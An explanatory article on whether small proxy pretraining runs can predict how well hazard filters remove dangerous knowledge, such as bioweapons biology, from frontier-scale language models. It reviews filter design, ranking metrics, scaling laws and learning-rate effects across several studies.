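# Do small pretraining runs predict how hazard filters will work on frontier-scale models?

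## What is a hazard filter, and why is it tested on small models?

A hazard filter is a procedure that removes text about a dangerous subject from the data used to pretrain a large language model, a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. It tends to pick up whatever that text contains, including French, Python, and some of what a person would need to know to culture a dangerous virus. Later stages teach the model to hold a conversation and refuse certain requests, but they leave most of the underlying knowledge in place, and attackers have repeatedly recovered it with cleverly worded prompts or a little further training. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give this as a reason to remove the unwanted text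 before pretraining starts.

### Pretraining, loss and compute

Models read text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a "7B model" has seven billion of them. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next. If the model gave that token probability *p*, the cross-entropy loss at that position is −ln *p*. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 2.30 for one tenth, and zero for certainty. The average loss over a whole text measures how poorly the model predicted it. Training adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of text to lower the loss.

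Loss also works as a rough test of knowledge. A model trained on no pharmacology will predict a pharmacology article poorly, so its loss on that article will be high. Rathi and Radford use loss on PubMed articles to measure how much medicine their small models have learned. Predicting medical text is not the same as giving useful medical answers, and they also test their largest models on exam questions.

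Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how that parameter should change.

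With a fixed compute budget, a developer can train a larger model or use more data. Compute-optimal training uses the balance that gives the lowest loss. The usual rule of thumb, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is about 20 tokens per parameter. Substituting D = 20P into C ≈ 6PD gives C ≈ 120P², so a compute-optimal model with ten times as many parameters takes about a hundred times as much compute to train.

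### How a filter decides what to remove

The developer first picks a forget domain, the subject the model should not learn. The subjects it should still learn make up the retain domain, and those closest to the forget domain are the hardest to preserve. For example, a filter aimed at bioweapons can easily remove ordinary microbiology too. Rathi and Radford use medicine as the forget domain and biology as the neighbouring subject to protect. They use medicine as a harmless substitute because they did not have the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities.

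The filter then scores each piece of text for how likely it is to belong to the forget domain, and removes whatever scores above a threshold. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one such filter. Its first stage is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from papers on dual-use biology. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the web documents, go straight into the training set. A small text classifier scores the rest in chunks and rejects a document if any chunk scores above the threshold. Because most documents skip the classifier, building and running the filter added less than 1% to the compute of a training run.

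How much text the filter removes depends heavily on the classifier's threshold. At 0.5, the two stages removed 0.94% of the web documents and 2.02% of a more scientific corpus that O'Brien and colleagues used late in training. At 0.0105, they removed about 5% of the scientific corpus. Skipping the classifier and rejecting everything the blocklist caught removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the scientific ones.

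Recall is the share of hazardous text that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed text that is hazardous. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision, because the filter also removes more harmless documents. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, and Rathi and Radford by default set their threshold where F1 is highest. That is a neutral choice for an experiment, but a developer worried about a catastrophe would presumably accept lower precision for higher recall.

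On labelled test documents, the blocklist had a recall of 98%. Its precision was 58% on scientific papers and 44% once the test also included web documents. These figures probably overstate its precision on ordinary web text, because more than a third of the test documents counted as hazardous, a far higher share than expected on the web. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier also classified as hazardous only about a ninth of the web documents the blocklist caught. Most of what the blocklist removes from an ordinary web corpus is therefore likely harmless.

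A filter with 98% recall can also miss thousands of hazardous documents. The web corpus held about 410 million documents. If one in a thousand were hazardous, a rate chosen only for illustration, the filter would miss about 8,200, and the model would train on these residual documents. The true number could be higher even at that rate, because the labelled examples came mostly from scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues worried that the classifier might miss hazardous material in lecture transcripts or news articles, so they had a language model rewrite papers in such forms to widen the classifier's training set.

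Both of their stages filter whole documents. Rathi and Radford also filter by token. If a harmless article contains two sentences of medical detail, a document filter has to discard the whole article or keep those sentences, whereas a token filter can cut only the sentences. They filter tokens either by loss masking, which leaves the flagged tokens in the model's context but doesn't train the model to predict them, or by removal, which replaces them with a placeholder so that they never reach the model.

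It is hard to know how closely any of this resembles the filters that large developers run. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers do not release their filtering scripts. Their survey concerns toxic and discriminatory text rather than weapons knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues similarly complain that several frontier developers mention having a hazard filter and none gives precise details of what it removed or how well it worked.

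### Paired runs and proxy models

Measuring a filter's effect on a model requires paired runs, which train the model once on the filtered data and once on the unfiltered data, with everything else the same. The difference between the two models on the forget domain is the filter's benefit, and the difference on the retain domain is the harm it does to knowledge the model should keep.

Filtering removes training text, and a model trained on less text will be somewhat worse at everything, so keeping all else alike means training both models on the same amount. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, drew their filtered set from a larger initial pool, so that both models in a pair saw the same number of examples. O'Brien and colleagues instead repeated a little of the remaining text, so that their filtered models trained on as many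 tokens as the unfiltered one.

The classifier that scores best on labelled documents may not make the best filter, so filters are also tested by pretraining models on the filtered data, even though this takes much more compute. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic built several classifiers for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and tested them on synthetic documents. The best, with an F1 of 0.96, was a large model prompted with a written definition of harmful content. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, came second with 0.94. Running the large model over a whole pretraining corpus would have taken too much compute, so they tried it as a second step after the small one. When they pretrained models on the filtered data, the two-step filter did worse than the small classifier alone, and even slightly raised scores on questions about weapons compared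 with no filtering. They suspect that this happened because real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones in the test.

So a developer needs a training run for each classifier at each threshold, plus an unfiltered baseline. These runs use proxy models, which are small models trained to compare data choices before a large run. For example, to compare document filters with token filters, Rathi and Radford trained 521M-parameter models on data from which they had removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. A developer uses runs like these to choose a classifier, set its threshold, and decide whether to filter at all, since a filter may not be worth using if it makes the model lose too much ordinary biology knowledge. The developer then applies these decisions to the target model, the large model whose behaviour the proxy is meant to predict.

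### The distance from proxy to frontier

Models can differ much more in training compute than in parameter count. Rathi and Radford's largest model has 1.8 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would train on about 36 billion tokens, or 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the compute formula. The models of O'Brien and colleagues have 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, about four times the compute-optimal amount, for 2.3 × 10²² FLOP.

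The largest model known in September 2025, xAI's Grok 4, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025). The estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used to train AI models, and Epoch's overview of its findings still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

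| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest token-filtering model | 61 million | 1.2 billion | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ | about 1 billion |
| Largest token-filtering model | 1.8 billion | 36 billion | 4 × 10²⁰ | about 1.3 million |
| Document-filtering model | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | about 22,000 |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | – | – | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

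All of these figures are approximate. O'Brien and colleagues give a higher figure for their own runs, 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, mainly because their software repeated some calculations to save memory. Using that figure shrinks the last gap to about 16,000. The frontier figure is much less certain. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and where they disclose too little for a direct estimate, Epoch AI has inferred it from a model's benchmark scores. The figure also covers all of Grok 4's training, while a hazard filter acts only on pretraining, which may be a good deal smaller. However, Epoch finds that the compute behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so there may well have been larger runs with no published figure. One forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives an informal guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ for the largest models of 2026, which deserves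 little weight. It would make every gap in the table two to three times wider, a small change compared with a factor of a million.

The millionfold gap in compute reflects both a larger model and more training data. Under C ≈ 120P², a compute-optimal model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have about two trillion parameters and train on about 40 trillion tokens, each roughly 1,100 times the figure for the 1.8B model. Frontier models do not follow this recipe exactly, but the estimate shows that they have far more capacity to learn than the small model. If the mix of text and the filter's recall stay the same, they also train on about a thousand times as many hazardous documents that the filter missed.

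Nobody tests filters directly at frontier scale because it would cost too much. One run of the 6.9B model took about 15,600 GPU-hours, or five days on 128 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the contract for all of the project's pretraining runs came to $476,000. At the same speed per chip, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take around 250 million GPU-hours. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an Epoch researcher's estimate that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs, and estimates that it would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Even a developer that already planned to train the filtered model would have to pay to train an otherwise identical unfiltered model for comparison, and the pair would test only one filter at one threshold. Each additional threshold would require another full run.

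Developers therefore have to reason from small models to large ones, and Rathi and Radford describe two opposed expectations about that step. Their own measurements lead them to expect that filtering has a larger effect as models grow. With more compute, an unfiltered model learns more about the forget domain, while a filtered model has little data there to learn from, so the gap between them widens. If that trend continues, a small paired run underestimates the filter's effect at the frontier.

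The other expectation is based on larger models tending to be more sample-efficient, meaning that they need fewer examples to learn the same thing. Rathi and Radford allow that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses, or from a handful of examples that a search tool retrieves. Filtering would then become more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it, and a series of small runs could show steady improvement up to the size where the trend reverses.

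## What would it mean for a small run to predict a large one?

Those two expectations disagree about how a filter's effect changes with model size. A developer doesn't always need to settle that question. Depending on the decision at hand, small runs might serve to predict any of four things about the target model:

- which of several filters works best, in order to choose between classifiers;
- whether a filter reduces the hazardous capability at all, in order to decide whether filtering is worth doing;
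- how large the reduction is, in order to set a threshold that justifies the harm to the retain domain;
- how much of the capability remains, in order to decide whether the model is safe to release and what other safeguards it needs.

Each prediction in the list needs more to carry over from proxy to target than the one above it, so it is usually harder to get right. The predictions are easy to confuse because the same small runs supply evidence on all of them.

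### Which filter is best

A developer choosing between filters only needs them to rank in the same order in small runs as in the large one. The small runs' scores can all be far too low, as long as the error is similar for each filter.

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, studied choices of this kind by training models of many sizes on 25 different pretraining datasets. Their measure of success is pairwise decision accuracy. Take every possible pair of datasets, and check whether the one that did better on the proxy also did better on the target:

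decision accuracy = pairs in the same order at both scales / all pairs.

Twenty-five datasets make 300 pairs, and guessing would get about half of them right. Two training runs on the same data can end with different scores because their random starting parameters and data order differ. Magnusson and colleagues therefore train the target three times on each dataset and compare the average scores.

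Decision accuracy is a rescaled version of an older statistic, Kendall's tau, as Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, show. If there are no ties, tau is twice the decision accuracy minus one, so a decision accuracy of 80% is a tau of 0.6. Both count how many pairs are out of order and ignore how far any one item has moved. Spearman rank correlation does take account of distance:

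ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's rank on the proxy and its rank on the target. It is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Suppose the proxy ranks five filters V, W, X, Y, Z from best to worst, and the target ranks them W, X, Y, Z, V. The proxy's top filter is the worst on the target. Four of the ten pairs are reversed, so decision accuracy is 60%, and Spearman correlation is 0. If the target's ranking were X, W, V, Z, Y instead, four pairs would still be reversed, but no filter would have moved more than two places, and the correlation would be 0.5.

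Neither measure reflects how much performance a developer loses by choosing the wrong filter, which may be very little if two filters perform almost equally well. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, therefore also report top-k regret. Suppose a developer tries the proxy's k best candidates at full scale. The regret is the difference in performance between the best of those k and the best candidate overall. When V falls from first to last, the regret for k = 1 is the full performance gap between the best and worst filters. For k = 2 it is zero, because W is among the two that the developer tries. At the frontier, each extra run is so expensive that k will usually have to be one.

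All of these measures depend on what counts as the true order of the datasets on the target. Magnusson and colleagues use the same training settings for every dataset, whereas Wang and colleagues tune the target's settings separately for each one, arguing that a real developer would. The two procedures could rank the same datasets differently.

Hazard filters are also harder to rank because they have to weaken the model in the forget domain while preserving its other capabilities. A filter that removed half the corpus might reduce forget-domain performance more than any other filter and still be useless. Rathi and Radford compare methods by how much they damage biology performance for the same rise in medical loss. Without some such rule, there is no single ranking for the small run to predict.

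### Whether a filter works at all

Small and large runs can rank filters in exactly the same order even if none of the filters reduces the hazard, so the developer also needs an unfiltered model for comparison.

If the score is loss on forget-domain text, "no filter" can be ranked as one more candidate, and even a very small model gives a usable figure. But the developer wants to know about a capability, which a small model may lack with or without the filter. Rathi and Radford tested their smaller models on medical exam questions and found the unfiltered ones too weak to show whether filtering was useful. O'Brien and colleagues trained their unfiltered 6.9B model just far enough to score about 50% on WMDP-Bio, a public four-option test of biology knowledge related to weapons, and used the rest of their compute for the filtering experiments.

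*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of a filter at several model sizes. Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. The team removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models of 8M, 35M, 150M, 650M and 3B parameters. Filtering already made the models significantly worse at filling in hidden parts of viral proteins at 35M and 150M. But on a more practical task, predicting how mutations affect a viral protein, it made a significant difference only at 650M and 3B. A developer who had tested that task only on models of 150M or smaller would have found no clear benefit from the filter, even though it has one at larger sizes.

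A small run can also make a filter look more useful than it would be at large scale. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) studied filters that remove low-quality text rather than hazards, and found that using no filter was best once there was enough compute. That result concerns general performance, so it doesn't imply that hazard filters stop working, but it does show that whether a filter helps or hurts can depend on scale.

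This prediction isn't always harder than ranking filters. A strong filter's effect may be obvious even when two similar filters are impossible to tell apart, though choosing the wrong one of those two makes little difference.

### How large the reduction is

To set a threshold, a developer has to weigh the filter's benefit against its harm, which requires a size as well as a direction. Raw accuracy is a poor measure of size on multiple-choice tests, because a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right. Chen and colleagues subtract chance before comparing the two models:

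relative score = (filtered accuracy − chance) / (unfiltered accuracy − chance).

A relative score of 1 means the filter changed nothing, and 0 means it reduced the model to guessing. A score above 1 means the filtered model did better than the unfiltered one. In their experiment, filtering lowered accuracy on questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Those accuracies are 8.7 and 5.8 points above chance, so the relative score is 0.67, which they report as a 33% reduction. If chance were not subtracted, the reduction would look like only 9%.

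If a model knows the answers to a share s of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is s + (1 − s)/4, or 25% + 0.75s. Subtracting the 25% expected from chance therefore leaves a score proportional to what the model knows. By this calculation, filtering reduced the share of known answers from about 11.6% to 7.7%. This is only approximate, because real models can also rule out an implausible option without knowing the answer.

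The formula magnifies small errors when the unfiltered model scores close to chance, as small models often do. If the unfiltered model scores 27%, an error of one point in the filtered model's accuracy changes the relative score by 0.5. If it scores 85%, the same error changes the relative score by less than 0.02. Chen and colleagues report an uncertainty of plus or minus 0.4 points for each accuracy. If those are independent standard errors, their 33% reduction is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way, before adding any error from extrapolating to a larger model.

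The relative score may also change as models grow. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as unclear whether larger and more sample-efficient models need increasingly extensive filtering. If they do, a filter with fixed recall will have a smaller relative effect on the target than on the proxy.

### How much capability remains

Rearranging the formula gives the filtered target's accuracy:

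filtered accuracy = chance + relative score × (unfiltered accuracy − chance).

Even a developer who knows the filter's exact relative effect still needs to know how capable the target model would be without the filter.

In a hypothetical example, filter A removes 80% of the score above chance on a four-option test, and filter B removes 50%. Each percentage is exactly the same on the proxy and the target.

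| | Proxy accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 34% | 85% |
| Filter A | 26.8% | 37% |
| Filter B | 29.5% | 55% |

The proxy predicted the filters' ranking and relative effect exactly. But with filter A, the proxy scored barely above chance, while the target scored 12 points above it. With filter B, the proxy scored 4.5 points above chance and the target scored 30 points above. If the models either know an answer or guess, the target with filter A knows 16% of the answers, which is more than the unfiltered proxy knows and far more than the 2.4% the proxy knows with the same filter.

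The proxies show that filter A beats filter B and removes about four-fifths of the hazardous capability a model would otherwise have. A developer who looked only at the proxies might conclude that A nearly eliminates the capability. Whether the remaining fifth is acceptable depends on the target model and on how much hazardous capability the developer will allow. Evidence that rankings or relative effects transfer therefore can't establish that a filtered frontier model will know little about the hazard.

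The same gap exists for compute slowdown, the measure Rathi and Radford use for loss. It is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on the forget domain. If the slowdown is 100 at every scale, a filtered model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP matches an unfiltered one trained with 10¹⁸. A filtered model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP matches an unfiltered one trained with 10²⁴, which could contain a great deal of knowledge about the domain.

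Something similar happened in the protein models, although the filter's effect did not stay constant. Maiwald and colleagues scored mutation predictions by their Spearman correlation with laboratory measurements. Between 8M and 3B parameters, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196. The filtered model's rose by 0.071, even though it had trained on no proteins labelled as viral. The filter therefore had a larger effect at 3B than at 8M, but the filtered model still improved. Its gain was 36% of the unfiltered model's, with a wide confidence interval of 13% to 60%. Most of the filter's effect on this task came from one family, the retroviruses, so the average is a poor guide to the model's performance on any particular virus.

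Even the unfiltered target's score is hard to forecast. The usual method is to fit a scaling law, a curve relating performance to compute or model size, to a series of small models and extend it to the large one. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, performance was too noisy to extrapolate, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, or fell as models improved overall.

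Newer methods may do better. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) forecasts scores on tests where the smallest models score zero and so provide no trend to extend. The researchers showed models part of a worked solution and fitted one curve for how accuracy changed with both model size and the amount shown. Setting that amount to zero gives a forecast for the original test. Across several model families, on tests of mathematics and expert knowledge, this cut the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3. The researchers suggest that such forecasts could help safety teams anticipate when larger models will acquire dangerous capabilities.

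This may not work for filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt, and a worked solution might supply what the filter had removed. The curve could then reflect how well the model uses a hint rather than what it knows. The finding also means that a low test score can understate the remaining risk, since a user with a search tool could supply the missing facts.

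Errors in forecasting a filter's relative effect matter more than errors in forecasting the unfiltered target's score. In the invented example, underestimating the unfiltered score by 21 points would lower the forecast for filter A by only 4.2 points, because A leaves 20% of the above-chance score. If A left 30% instead, the target would score 43% rather than 37%. On the proxy, the same change would raise accuracy by 0.9 points, which a developer could easily mistake for noise.

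A good forecast of a large model's score doesn't guarantee a good ranking. Heineman and colleagues found that the two depend on different properties of a test. Small models ranked datasets more reliably on tests where scores were widely spread relative to their fluctuations late in training. Errors in forecasting a 13B model's score tended to be larger on tests where that model's own score fluctuated more. A forecast within four points of the true score would be good by current standards, but a developer couldn't use such forecasts to tell which of two filters was better if they differed by two points, unless the errors for both were in the same direction.

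## Do rankings of datasets found at small scale hold at larger scale?

Ranking is usually the easiest of the four predictions, and researchers can test it directly by training small and large models on every candidate dataset. The main studies of this kind compare ordinary pretraining datasets rather than hazard filters, so their results apply to filters only by analogy.

### How often small models pick the better dataset

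Magnusson and colleagues built their 25 datasets from well-known web corpora and variants of them. Some variants leave out a source, such as Reddit or computer code, while others mix two corpora or keep only the documents that a quality classifier scores highest. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each dataset and ranked the datasets by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The project took about 820,000 GPU-hours, more than fifty times as many as one run of O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9B model, which helps explain why the targets are no larger than 1B.

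Models with 150M parameters put about 80% of the pairs of datasets in the same order as the 1B models did, using about a fiftieth of the compute. With 300 pairs, that means about 60 were in the wrong order.

That figure averages over easy and hard pairs. A developer comparing several similar filters has mostly hard pairs to decide, and shouldn't expect to get 80% of them right. Some of the 60 wrong predictions, though, may be errors in the target's ranking rather than the proxy's. For some datasets, the 1B model's score on a single benchmark had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points across training runs on the same data, so the difference between two three-run averages could have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points.

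Decision accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's compute and varied greatly between benchmarks. Models with 100,000 times less compute than the target ranked the datasets fairly consistently on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, the only proxies that did better than guessing were partly trained copies of the 1B target model.

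Small models often predicted dataset rankings better when Magnusson and colleagues scored them by the average probability they gave to the correct answer instead of by accuracy. A small model may get almost every question wrong and still give the correct answers more probability after training on one dataset than on another. On two coding tests, this change raised decision accuracy from about chance to 80%. With probability scores, decision accuracy also passed 80% on ARC, HellaSwag (a test of choosing how a passage continues) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), using 0.01% of the target's compute. The change did not help on two mathematics tests, and plain accuracy tended to become the better guide as proxies approached the target's size.

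The team also tried eight ways of fitting a scaling law to several small models and ranking the datasets by their extrapolated scores. In principle, this can identify a dataset that does worse than another at small scale but better at large scale, which a ranking at one size can't. None of the eight predicted the ranking at the target size better than a ranking at a single small size did for the same compute.

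### Whether data influences small and large models alike

These results concern benchmark scores, but hazard-filter experiments often measure loss. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of about 40M to 760M parameters on ten datasets and measured their loss on six sets of test text. For each test set, they checked whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss also gave the 760M model a low loss.

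Dataset rankings generally held at larger scale. Losses on the small and larger models correlated strongly, even when the small model was a 57M-parameter proxy trained with 175 times less compute. (The appendix gives this model 80M parameters and 85 times less compute, so the exact gap is unclear.) With 370 times less compute, the correlation weakened on two of the six test sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA. TriviaQA tests knowledge of specific facts, so it is the closest of the six to what a hazard filter is meant to affect.

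On two multiple-choice tests, the proxies' losses correlated strongly with the large model's even though the proxies' accuracy was no better than guessing. Loss might therefore still rank filters correctly when a small model is too weak to answer any questions about a forget domain. But the choice of loss matters. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), which reuses the 25 datasets and 1B target of Magnusson and colleagues, reports that loss on generic text poorly predicts benchmark performance.

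The ten datasets also differed widely. One contained only Wikipedia articles, one only scientific papers, one only files in a text-formatting language, and one only documents that an algorithm picked because they made models worse. A model of any size trained only on the text-formatting files will probably predict ordinary web text badly. High correlations across such different datasets are weak evidence that small models can rank two nearly identical ones.

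Khaddaj and colleagues also studied the influence of individual training examples, which is closer to the problem of a few residual documents. Data attribution methods estimate how much each training example raised or lowered a model's loss on a given test example. The team computed these estimates for image classifiers of different sizes, then checked how well each set of estimates predicted the largest classifier's losses when it was trained on random subsets of the data. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the rank correlation was 0.21 for estimates from the largest classifier itself, and at least 0.19 for estimates from classifiers up to 1,000 times smaller. Estimates from smaller classifiers were therefore at most slightly less accurate, but even the best estimates predicted the losses poorly.

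They then used attribution from small language models to choose training data for the 760M model. Every proxy chose better data than random selection did, but the benefit began to shrink once the proxy used about four times less compute than the target. *CoLoR-Filter* (Brandfonbrener, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used a different method, in which a pair of 150M models selected text for a 1.2B model. The 1.2B model matched one trained on 25 billion randomly chosen tokens while using 25 times less data for predicting books and 11 times less for multiple-choice questions. Small models can therefore find data that helps a larger one, but this is a weaker result than finding the data that would help it most, because almost any sensible selection might beat a random one.

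### How a small change in learning rate reverses a ranking

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves a model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Most comparisons of datasets train every small model at the same learning rate. This can determine how the datasets rank, even though it seems fair.

Wang and colleagues trained 125M-parameter models on a web corpus called DCLM and on a version with more of the repetitive documents removed. They used two similar learning rates, both typical in practice. The original corpus gave a better validation loss (the loss on text held out from training) and better average benchmark scores at the lower rate, but the more heavily filtered version did better on both measures at the slightly higher rate.

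The same problem appeared when they trained a 1B model on six mixtures of higher- and lower-quality web text. At a learning rate of 0.003, a 70:30 mixture looked best. When each mixture had its own best learning rate, a 50:50 mixture reached a loss more than 0.05 lower than the 70:30 mixture did.

Their explanation considers a single training step. Let η be the learning rate, *g* the gradient of the loss on the training data, and *v* the gradient of the validation loss. A second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point by its slope and curvature there, gives

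change in validation loss ≈ −η (v · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg,

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss. The term v · g measures alignment. It is positive when a step that reduces the loss on the training data also reduces the validation loss. The term gᵀHg measures curvature along the step, and when it is positive, a longer step gains less than the alignment alone would suggest.

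The alignment term grows with η and the curvature term with η², so alignment dominates at low learning rates and curvature matters more as the rate rises. The values below are invented to show how this can reverse a ranking.

| | Alignment | Curvature | Loss change at η = 0.0001 | Loss change at η = 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 1.0 | 1,000 | −0.000095 | −0.000255 |
| Dataset B | 0.9 | 200 | −0.000089 | −0.000261 |

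Dataset A reduces the loss more at the lower learning rate, and dataset B reduces it more at the higher one. Their ranking reverses where the learning rate η equals twice the difference in alignment divided by the difference in curvature, which here is 0.00025. Real training takes thousands of steps and the gradients change throughout, so this gives an intuition for the reversals rather than a proof.

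### Training proxies at a very low learning rate

Wang and colleagues suggest training every proxy model at a very low learning rate, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, whereas the usual rate for their 125M model is 3 × 10⁻⁴. This avoids the many extra runs needed to tune the learning rate separately for each dataset.

They tested this on 23 datasets with proxies of 70M to 125M parameters and targets of up to 1B. For each dataset, they tuned the target's learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters from growing large). The project took more than 20,000 training runs. With a 774M target, the Spearman correlation between the proxy's ranking and the target's was below 0.75 at standard learning rates, but rose above 0.92 for all three families of proxy at low learning rates. The correlation rose above 0.95 between a 125M proxy and a 1B target. The paper's introduction gives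 the learning rate for this last result as 10⁻⁵, while the graph's caption gives 10⁻⁶. Both are in the recommended range.

A developer who used a proxy trained at the standard rate, and tried only its top few datasets on the target, could end up with a validation loss more than 0.25 worse than the best available. The standard rate did particularly badly on individual subjects. When Wang and colleagues ranked datasets by loss on one part of their validation text at a time, many of the correlations were near zero or negative, and low rates improved nearly all of them. This matters for hazard filters because their main score is usually loss on a single subject.

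A correlation above 0.95 can't be compared directly with a decision accuracy of 80% because the two measures use different scales. The studies also used different datasets, one mainly ranked them by loss and the other by benchmark accuracy, and only one tuned its targets. The improvement from lowering the learning rate within one study is therefore stronger evidence than the comparison between studies.

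Wang and colleagues also checked their explanation by measuring alignment directly over the first 2,000 training steps. At low learning rates, the alignment scores of the 125M and 774M models had a correlation above 0.98 across the 23 datasets. At higher rates, the small model's alignment scores still predicted the tuned target's ranking fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.88, even where the correlation using its loss fell below 0.4. So alignment seems to carry much of the information that transfers across scale, and high learning rates seem to obscure it.

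### What the theorem proves

Wang and colleagues also prove a theorem about random-feature models. These are two-layer networks in which the first layer's parameters are random and only the second layer learns. They are much simpler than language models, but mathematicians can work out how they train.

Suppose two datasets would lead to different validation losses if the network were infinitely wide and trained as well as possible. By the theorem, a finite network gives the same ranking, on average over training runs, if it is wide enough, trains for enough steps, and has a learning rate within a certain range. Large, well-tuned networks approach the same infinite-width losses, so they should give the same ranking too.

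The range of learning rates also has a lower limit, a constant divided by the number of training steps, so a network with a very low learning rate must train for a very long time. In effect, the proof assumes that the network learns most of what it can. The language-model proxies don't, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such low rates converge too slowly for complete training. The measurements of alignment are therefore better evidence for the method in language models than the theorem is.

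The theorem's assumptions also fit hazard filters badly. It requires each dataset to give every possible input at least some coverage and a single correct answer. Then two datasets with the same correct answers have the same infinite-width loss, however much each covers a particular subject, so there is no difference between them for the theorem to preserve. An imperfect hazard filter is close to this case, because it mostly changes how often a subject appears, not which statements about it are correct. A perfect filter would remove the subject entirely, which breaks the assumption that the data covers every input.

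### A test with a 7B target

All the pretraining studies above stop at target models of about 1B parameters. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) goes up to 7B, but it compares datasets for fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining. It ranks seven ways of choosing the fine-tuning data, all found in a search with a 1.5B model.

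| Selection method | Score at 1.5B | Score at 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.96 | 51.92 |
| 2 | 42.23 | 51.90 |
| 3 | 36.29 | 51.76 |
| 4 | 34.79 | 50.33 |
| 5 | 39.06 | 49.22 |
| 6 | 25.74 | 44.54 |
| 7 | 25.90 | 39.47 |

The 1.5B and 7B models ranked 17 of the 21 pairs of methods (81%) in the same order, and the Spearman correlation was 0.82. Method 2 was best at 1.5B, and at 7B it was only 0.02 points worse than the best method. But the 1.5B results did not predict a large difference between methods 6 and 7. The two were almost tied at 1.5B, with method 7 slightly ahead, but method 6 was 5 points better at 7B.

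Seven methods are too few for a precise estimate, and fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned most of what it knows. The result is encouraging for scaling from 1.5B to 7B, but it shows little about pretraining filters. The paper presents the larger run as a supporting check and recommends validating small-model results at larger scale.

### From datasets to hazard filters

The increase in compute from small runs to frontier models is much larger than the increases tested in these experiments. The 80% figure covers a fiftyfold increase. Going from Rathi and Radford's 1.8B model to the estimated compute of Grok 4 would take between three and four successive fiftyfold increases. Some of the probability scores worked across a 10,000-fold gap in compute, which is closer to the gap between O'Brien and colleagues' model and Grok 4, but only for models with 1B parameters or fewer.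 These studies can't show whether ranking errors accumulate over further increases or stay at about one pair in five.

Hazard filters also produce datasets that are much more alike than the 23 datasets of Wang and colleagues. Even the heaviest filter that O'Brien and colleagues applied to their web corpus kept more than 90% of the documents, so most of the corpus was the same whichever filter they used. The nearest equivalents among the 23 datasets are six versions of the Pile, a large mixed corpus, each missing one source, such as GitHub or the medical archive PubMed Central. Removing an entire archive is much less selective than removing only its dangerous articles.

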